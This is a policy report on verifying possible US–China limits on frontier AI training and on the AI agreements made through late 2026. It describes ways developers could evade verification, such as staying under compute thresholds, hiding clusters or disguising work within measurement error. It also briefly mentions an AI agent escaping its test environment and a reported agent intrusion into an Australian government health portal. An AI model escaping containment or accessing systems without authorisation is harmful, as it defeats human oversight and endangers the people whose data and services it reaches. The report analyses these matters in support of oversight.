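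In Daley's version, national laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. Existing rules call for less. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU's AI Act and a 2023 American reporting order, since revoked, both relied on companies' own figures. The UN's scientific advisers conclude in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, but no independent evaluator has a right to continuing access while a model is in training.

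A technical secretariat that both countries govern would receive the reports, compare them with lists of chips and ask for access where the two did not match. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes a range of responses to ambiguous evidence. The checkers could ask for an explanation, investigate a site, demand closer monitoring there or require a cluster to pause. If the breach was clear and serious, the other party could stop complying or impose sanctions and export controls.

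It may be unclear whether to blame a company or its government for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory, so that a government that fails to do so comes under suspicion itself. Speed also matters because, as Daley notes, checkers who discover a run after the developer has finished it and copied the model get information but no warning.

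### Why a compute threshold wears down

The calculation gives the size of a training run but not its purpose. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use training compute as a proxy for danger because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss a better rule in detail.

There is also no agreed limit on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a limit. The strictest of the four would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the most lenient those above 10^27. The cluster in the example would reach the first limit in three days and the second in about eight years.

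Better algorithms lower the compute that a developer needs. If the amount needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years 1,250 chips could do in 90 days what once took 10,000, using about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer could then match a model that was at the frontier when the parties signed, while staying below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Developers can also gain ability outside the original training run by fine-tuning an existing model, distilling a stronger one, or enlarging a model after its first training. They can also let the finished model use far more compute on each answer, for example by making many attempts and keeping the best. Ansari lists all four as loopholes in compute thresholds. The last is a particular problem because training records don't show the extra ability.

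Lowering the threshold every year would help, but would bring universities and small companies under the rules. In one of the eight proposals, monitoring already begins at the equivalent of 16 H100s. Baker and colleagues doubt that an agreement could hold back any ability indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the newest models, so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

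### Checking a declared run

With on-chip attestation, the AI chip records its own activity. When the chip starts, built-in hardware ensures it is running approved system software. The software then logs which code and data the chip processes, and signs the log with a secret key stored in the chip so a checker can detect any change to it. This could give the fullest view of what a chip has done. But Baker and colleagues think the security features of current AI chips are unlikely to be robust. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features, and fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of chips.

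Ansari, writing nine months later, is no more optimistic about timing. A tamper-resistant counter of operations inside each chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Chips also have some cryptographic methods built in permanently, so a weakness in one of them can require new hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said which methods their December discoveries affect, so most outsiders cannot yet tell whether attestation designs would have to change.

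A different approach keeps the checking equipment separate from the AI chips. The developer hands over a sealed record of the run, which it cannot change later, and devices on the network cables capture some of the data passing between the chips. The checkers then repeat randomly chosen segments of the run on other computers. If the results do not match the record, the developer's declaration was false. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a version that engineers could quickly fit to existing data centres. Each side would supply computers it trusts for the repeat calculations, and the two sides would compare answers.

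Random sampling makes this affordable. If a developer has falsified a share f of the segments and the checkers repeat n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 2% of the segments are false and checkers repeat 200 of them, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 98%. But the sample covers only the work that the developer declared. To find undeclared work on the same chips, checkers could measure electricity use and compare it with what the declared work should need. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a measurement error of 5% could hide the work of 5,000 chips, enough to complete the example run in 180 days.

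Software that classifies work from its power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari. Those tests took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the method against a developer trying to disguise its work.

### Finding undeclared chips

Repeating calculations only helps if verifiers know where the chips are. A chip register would give every new AI chip an identity and track it from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today because so few factories help make the chips. For example, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

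Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes about 1.1 million of the others to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters like the one in the example.

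A chip's location is easier to check than what it is computing. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay shows the farthest away the chip could be. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. On November 30 Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A bill to make tracking compulsory is still before Congress.

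*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that enforcing export controls could provide practice for a treaty. But Beijing will not readily trust a system that Washington runs to keep chips out of China. China would want a share in running it and assurance that the Americans could not use it to switch chips off.

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and gives off so much heat that it usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. At 1,000 H100s the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small clusters,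 because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power.

These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Their estimate of what satellites can find is based on a single public study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

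People may notice violations that instruments miss. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models, so a secret frontier project would need many people to keep quiet. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know about such a project. Whistleblowing is also riskier in China than in the United States, so it would probably reveal more about American violations than about Chinese ones. In May the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

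The table compares how ready the main methods are. Methods in the third column that need only engineering do not require new basic research.

| Method | Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Work from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Feasible with inspections, but existing chips are a problem | Needs engineering (Ansari) |
| Satellites and power data | A useful supplement that a determined state could evade | Reliable above about 10 megawatts without concealment (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
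| On-chip attestation | Severe security problems | Needs research before it can cover a large training run (Ansari) |
| Network devices and repeat calculations | Can be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain | A detailed design for quick installation (Cankaya) |
| Inspectors on site | Interviews are simple, but their reliability is unclear | Ready now, but labour-intensive and not continuous (Ansari) |
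| Whistleblowers | Ready now, but their reliability is unclear | Less useful for small sites with few staff (Koopmanschap and Barten) |

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. Verification today would therefore work best for very large sites and chips not yet made, and worst for activity inside a known data centre.

### How much warning is enough?

Slow detection makes cheating more attractive, and the time available to detect it may shrink while an agreement is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which both countries stop advancing their models but keep adding chips. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader's frozen model. Two years into the pause, it would have much more compute and need only 5.7 months.

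The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so it must pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could not begin if it cost twice as much.

The problem gets worse as the rivals become more equal. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but they suggest that a multi-year pause would have to limit the growth of compute as well as its use.

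### What inspectors would learn

Gan's model leaves out the risk that closer monitoring will expose a country's weaknesses to its rival. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists whose work Daley draws on, argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to assure a rival can also reveal those weaknesses. The trade-off is worst where permitted and forbidden activities share a building, as they can in an AI data centre.

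To check a run against a threshold, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also let them work out how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do secret work, and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process. Even summary figures could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments if reported regularly, and a record of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is.

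Daley argues that better technology can narrow the room for agreement, though he accepts that it can also ease the trade-off by letting states verify more while intruding less. Suppose the Americans need at least 12 visits a year to be confident of catching a violation, and the Chinese would tolerate up to 15, so an agreement is possible. Now suppose that AI tools extract much more information from each visit. The Americans then need only nine visits, but the Chinese will accept only eight because each one reveals more, so agreement is impossible even though monitoring has improved.

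The numbers are invented, and technology could just as well move them the other way. But the data inspectors collect today will still exist when rivals have stronger models to analyse them, so a cautious government will assume the worst about what they will reveal and release less. That leaves its rival less certain and more likely to ask for further access.

The United States and the Soviet Union found it tolerable to tell each other where their nuclear bases were, although the information could have helped an attacker. Baker and colleagues therefore see less difficulty in declaring where data centres are than in revealing what runs inside them.

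### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They asked for seven inspections a year, but Nikita Khrushchev offered three because the Soviets saw inspections as a chance to spy.

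Each government chose its number by judging how much doubt it could accept and how much access it could allow, rather than by a technical calculation. Suppose a country hid one test among 50 unexplained tremors and the inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would give them a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven would give them a 14% chance. Real inspectors would choose better, but no plausible number of visits could have guaranteed finding the test.

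The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty wording, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where violations were easier to detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which would have required inspections, and both countries continued them for decades.

Scientific uncertainty gave opponents of a complete ban a lasting argument. An explosion inside a large underground cavity sends out a weaker signal. Opponents assumed that a cheater could easily use this method, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. Daley expects the same argument over AI. Governments will have to decide how large a hidden run the monitoring must detect, how reliably and how soon. Opponents can treat any imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement can't be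 verified.

An agreement on AI could follow the 1963 compromise on nuclear testing and cover only what outsiders can see, such as very large data centres. Developers would then probably put more effort into smaller sites and into computing after training, just as nuclear testing moved underground.

### The case that verification can work

NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of AI arms control, argues that China wants it because China would cheat while American law made the United States comply. It also rejects counting and capping AI like a class of weapons, because AI is a general-purpose technology. The risk of cheating is a reason to refuse an agreement that rests on trust, but a weaker reason to refuse one that China could not secretly break. The objection to counting applies more to the uses of AI than to chips, which inspectors can count.

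Optimists reply that computers can check data without showing it to anyone. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to the other. Both sides can examine the program line by line to confirm that it reports only the answer, whereas a human inspector can remember anything they see. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have shown in a trial that several organisations can combine private data this way.

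Harack considers this technology good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from American or Chinese hackers. To protect such secrets, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre guarded by both countries. A developer would keep a sealed record of its work and later bring the underlying data to the centre. A program there would check that the data matched the sealed record and that the work followed the rules, and only the verdict would leave the building. Harack estimates that a complete system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

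Nuclear history gives some reason for optimism. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, argues that with enough preparation, verification would be no harder for AI than the verification states managed in nuclear arms control. The preparation would include secure ways to check chips and an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could expand quickly in a crisis. This is demanding, since scientists worked for two decades to lay the foundations for verifying a complete nuclear test ban.

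Some of the preparation has begun. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24 by a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, calls for joint research on methods that both countries could trust. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre. Engineers at Amodo, a group developing verification tools, say they need companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

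Daley proposes that scientists from both countries test each method before their governments take firm positions. The tests would measure what the method detects and what else it reveals. This would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection whenever an agreement came close, though it would not settle how much doubt is acceptable.

### Caps on power and chips

Governments could avoid much of the intrusion by limiting new data-centre capacity, which is a cruder target than training runs. The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, by an investor who signed a statement on superintelligence, proposes that the United States and China cap the gigawatts of new data centres they build. Sites of that size are visible from space and give off unmistakable heat, so inspectors could confirm the cap without learning what any chip was doing.

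Such a cap would slow the growth of compute but would not restrict any particular run. At 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100s, a one-gigawatt site holds about a million of the chips, which could finish the example run in 22 hours. Existing sites could therefore keep training frontier models, and the cap would restrain developers only once they needed more compute than those sites could supply.

An equal cap on electric power would not give the United States and China equal compute, because Chinese chips appear to need more electricity for the same work. Beijing would probably ask for a larger allowance, and Washington would worry about what China could do with it once its chips improved. The cap would also loosen for everyone as chips became more efficient. If they did 40% more work per watt each year, the same power would provide more than five times the compute after five years.

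| Limit | What checkers measure | Ease of checking | Cost to civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to declare large training runs | The work of each large cluster | Hard, because it needs records from inside | Low, since development continues |
| Ban on runs above a threshold | The same | Hard, for the same reason | Moderate, since better models arrive later but existing ones stay in use |
| Cap on chip production | The output of a few factories | Moderate, since inspectors enter factories but not data centres | High, since every user has fewer chips |
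| Cap on new data-centre power | Large construction sites | Easiest, since much is visible from outside | High, since it limits all cloud services |

The blog post plays down the harm to civilian users, arguing that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do. It also claims that a slower build-out would save the laboratories money but lower share prices. If demand for AI services kept growing, however, a power cap would make them more expensive for hospitals and small companies as well as for laboratories. Governments could spare these users by exempting data centres that only serve customers. But inspectors would then have to find out what the chips in those data centres were doing, so the cap would no longer be easy to verify from outside.

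## What the governments have agreed so far

As of December 5, 2026, no government has accepted an international cap on training runs, AI chips or data-centre power. The United States and China have agreed to talk regularly, to warn each other about AI accidents and, according to the Americans, to keep people involved in major military decisions. These promises require both countries to give up far less than a limit on development would, and most would be hard to check.

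### Early steps, 2023 to 2025

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The declaration recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The participants promised to study the risks together, but the declaration set no duties that anyone could later check.

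American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and never announced a second round.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The agreement required no change in American policy, because the United States had already adopted the same position in 2022. Neither side can check the other's compliance, since the relevant software runs inside military command centres. The agreement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a president could still make that decision based on a model's assessment of whether an incoming missile was real. Russia, which has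 the largest nuclear arsenal, was not a party.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, although the statement put no limit on frontier models. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes a shift that year from safety towards innovation, sovereignty and competition.

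### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May 2026, but only the Chinese government announced a result. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had "constructive exchanges" on AI and that the two governments would hold a dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths, but not AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke publicly about the AI talks that month, so the omission was not a denial.

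Asia Times (2026) reports that by July, intellectual property protection was also near the top of the planned agenda. That would presumably have included American complaints about distillation. Neither government mentioned the subject when it listed what the two sides had agreed on AI in September.

### Washington, September 2026

The United States and China held the first AI talks of Trump's second term a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington on September 23 to 25. The talks were part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the two sides. During the visit, Trump and Xi established a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

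The two official accounts agree on this much but differ in the details. The White House published the American account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces its main points. Xinhua published the Chinese account, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

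| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Agreement to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. He uses the term for AI in general, not only for superintelligence in the usual sense. This broader use could cause trouble if officials had to decide whether a fairly ordinary AI agent that had escaped its test environment counted as an "SI incident".

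The Chinese account adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum would be separate from the AI channel, although a single AI model could cause both a civilian accident and a military crisis.

Trump ruled out a slowdown as soon as the visit ended. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or a year and a half, longer than the four to ten months researchers have measured, and said he did not want to share the technology with China.

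### What the incident channel still lacks

The September announcements did not define an incident, specify which offices would run the channel or set a deadline for a warning. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by groups outside government, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the scope was still unclear in late November.

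Specialists interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge would expect one when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning but produce many more reports, while under Chan's the warning might come only after the damage had occurred.

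The channel matters because an accident and an attack can look the same from outside. Suppose Chinese officials trace an intrusion to an American server and think accident and attack are equally likely. They also expect Washington to report 80% of accidents and to falsely describe 20% of its attacks as accidents. If Washington reports an accident, the chance that the intrusion was an attack falls from 50% to 20%. If Washington stays silent, the chance rises to 80%. If Washington described attacks as accidents at the same rate as it reported real accidents, the chance would stay at 50% whether or not it sent a report.

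Washington may be silent only because it does not yet know about the accident. Triolo therefore argues that the United States and China first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The American framework for testing frontier models is voluntary, and California's law on frontier AI gives developers up to 15 days to report most critical incidents to the state, which is too long for a crisis that develops in hours.

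The United States and the Soviet Union made a much more specific warning agreement in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. AI incidents are harder to define because there are more kinds of them, and reporting one could reveal how a laboratory contains its models or how an intelligence agency noticed an intruder. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects such information.

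A channel is also useless if one side doesn't answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

The arrangement does not include other countries. VOA reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government health-data portals. The September announcements would not require the United States to warn Australia or the European Union about such an intrusion.

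### Did the November dialogue take place?

On October 8 a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. Such an exchange would go beyond a warning system, because each side would learn how the other decides that a model is safe. Each could also learn which dangerous abilities the other's tests fail to detect.

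The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next round for November 27. As of December 5, there was no public confirmation that it had taken place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on November 19, and The Korea Times had expected that meeting to be the next "exchange". But an hour-long meeting between presidents cannot replace technical talks about thresholds and contacts.

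Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, Bessent and He can make deals that involve both chips and safety, which separate technical teams could not. But a tariff dispute could interrupt the safety talks, especially if the trade truce lapses in January. Chinese negotiators also have to discuss AI safety with the department responsible for the November chip rule.

### Shenzhen, November 19, 2026

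On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed at their Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is the most significant claim about the meeting, but it comes only from the American side, and no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

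The Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general, but not military decisions. The Lima promise of 2024 was narrower, but it is the stronger commitment because both governments put it in writing.

Bessent's wording also leaves unclear what makes an operation "major" and what a person has to do to be "involved". A general could meet the requirement by approving a list of 500 targets in ten minutes, even if a model had chosen every one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

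Such a loose rule would barely constrain either army. A stricter one, requiring a person to examine the evidence for each target, would slow both down. China's armed forces want AI partly to make decisions faster than their opponents, as Liao notes, and the stricter rule would take away some of that advantage.

Trump said that he and Xi both wanted AI regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. The statements are compatible if he wanted only national rules, but China can learn little from them about what agreement the United States would sign.

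Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. The three leaders declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable. None of the declaration's four points concerns AI, according to Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026), a Romanian news report. The three countries with the largest nuclear arsenals therefore missed a chance to extend the Lima promise to Russia.

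### The United Nations

The UN process includes far more countries. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop it, both by consensus. In August 2025 the Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all member states, with meetings planned in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

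Neither body can limit a training run or inspect a data centre, and both deal only with non-military AI. This restriction is awkward for general-purpose models because the panel can study whether a model might escape human control in a company, but not what would happen if an army used the same model.

China supports a central role for the UN. Guo repeated that position three days after the Washington summit and promised to continue talks with the United States, according to a Japanese-language report from Xinhua. The US government rejects international control of AI and opposed the appointment of the panel. A UN forum lets smaller countries express their views, but it cannot slow frontier development while the United States, which has most of the world's compute, rejects its authority.

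### The G20 in Miami and Manchester

The G20, a group of large economies, includes the United States, China and the EU and is small enough to negotiate in detail. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, its members endorsed "human-centered" AI in Johannesburg in November 2025, but the United States stayed away and declined to join the declaration.

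The next G20 summit will take place at Trump's golf resort near Miami on December 14 and 15, 2026. Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* lists its main topics as deregulation, energy security and new technologies, and adds that South Africa was not invited. Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump says Xi will attend. It would be their fourth meeting of the year, and they could use it to put in writing the military agreement that Bessent described.

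Britain takes over the G20 presidency after Miami. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at a summit on November 27 and 28, 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles:

- Humans stay in control of AI, can tell when it is going wrong and can intervene.
- Developers disclose what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
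- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and governments keep it away from people who would misuse it.

The second and third principles would help with problems the US–China talks have not resolved. Quick reporting of incidents would give governments information to send through a warning channel, and outside experts could check some of the companies' claims. The UK AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the Miami summit.

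The compact does not yet limit the pace of development, although its first principle could lead to such a limit. In a letter that Burnham cited, the institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. If governments took the first principle literally, developers would have to stop whenever they could not show that they would remain in control. A weaker reading would require only that a person be able to switch the system off.

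The G20 works by consensus, so Burnham needs American and Chinese approval for an agreement. Britain is expected to avoid major moves in Miami and begin private talks, according to a Politico report summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. One official described the approach as something like a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could not set the pace of frontier development without the United States and China. Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, are not G20 members in their own right.

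### Warnings and human control, but no speed limit

The table compares the main texts and proposals on what they would cost, how anyone could check them and who is outside them.

| Commitment | Cost in capability | Means of checking | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None | None | Most developing countries |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Almost none | None | Other nuclear powers |
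| Incident channel, September 2026 | Little | Each side can compare warnings with the intrusions it detects | Everyone except the US and China |
| Human involvement in major military operations, November 2026 | Little, unless the rule is strict | None | Everyone except the US and China |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Depends on the meaning of "control" | Independent experts | Countries outside the G20 |

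The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed on warnings and on human control of weapons, but not on the pace of development. The evidence for this pattern is limited to only a few agreements over two years, and Beijing has not publicly confirmed the most recent. Neither government is publicly known to have offered the other a specific limit on frontier training. Their refusal to slow down unilaterally does not show how they would respond to a reciprocal offer that included inspections and some relief from chip controls.

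The United States and China accepted promises about nuclear and military decisions that neither can check, so verification alone cannot explain what they have agreed to. A better explanation is that these promises required little sacrifice. If China secretly broke the Shenzhen promise, the United States would lose little that it had not already expected to lose. But if China secretly broke a limit on frontier training, it could gain months on an American industry that had slowed down. A government can accept a promise it cannot check when a breach would do it little harm, and it needs verification only when the promise requires a real sacrifice.

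Bessent likewise said that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead.

### First steps or a substitute for limits?

Supporters of the talks think small agreements make larger ones possible. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for future cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal for now is to discuss how each country sees the risks. If American and Chinese officials learned to report accidents honestly, they would have some of the definitions and contacts that a treaty on training runs would need.

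Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship can support, because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up. The agreements give leaders an achievement to announce without asking any laboratory to slow down, which could ease the pressure for real limits. Some of that pressure comes from Congress, where Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

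The Cold War partly supports both views. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial nuclear test ban that August. In 1971 they agreed to report nuclear accidents, and eight months later they signed their first limits on long-range missiles. But those limits came almost nine years after the hotline, and by then each side had built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

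Governments may not have nine years with AI. The UK AI Security Institute believes, though with high uncertainty, that on the current course AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them. A warning channel would still be worth having, because it could stop an accident from starting a conflict, but it would not give safety researchers more time.

These agreements could lead to limits, depending on whether the United States and China define what counts as an incident, name the offices that will handle warnings and require their own companies to report incidents. The United States could require reporting without China's consent, and the records would also help check compliance with a later agreement on training runs.
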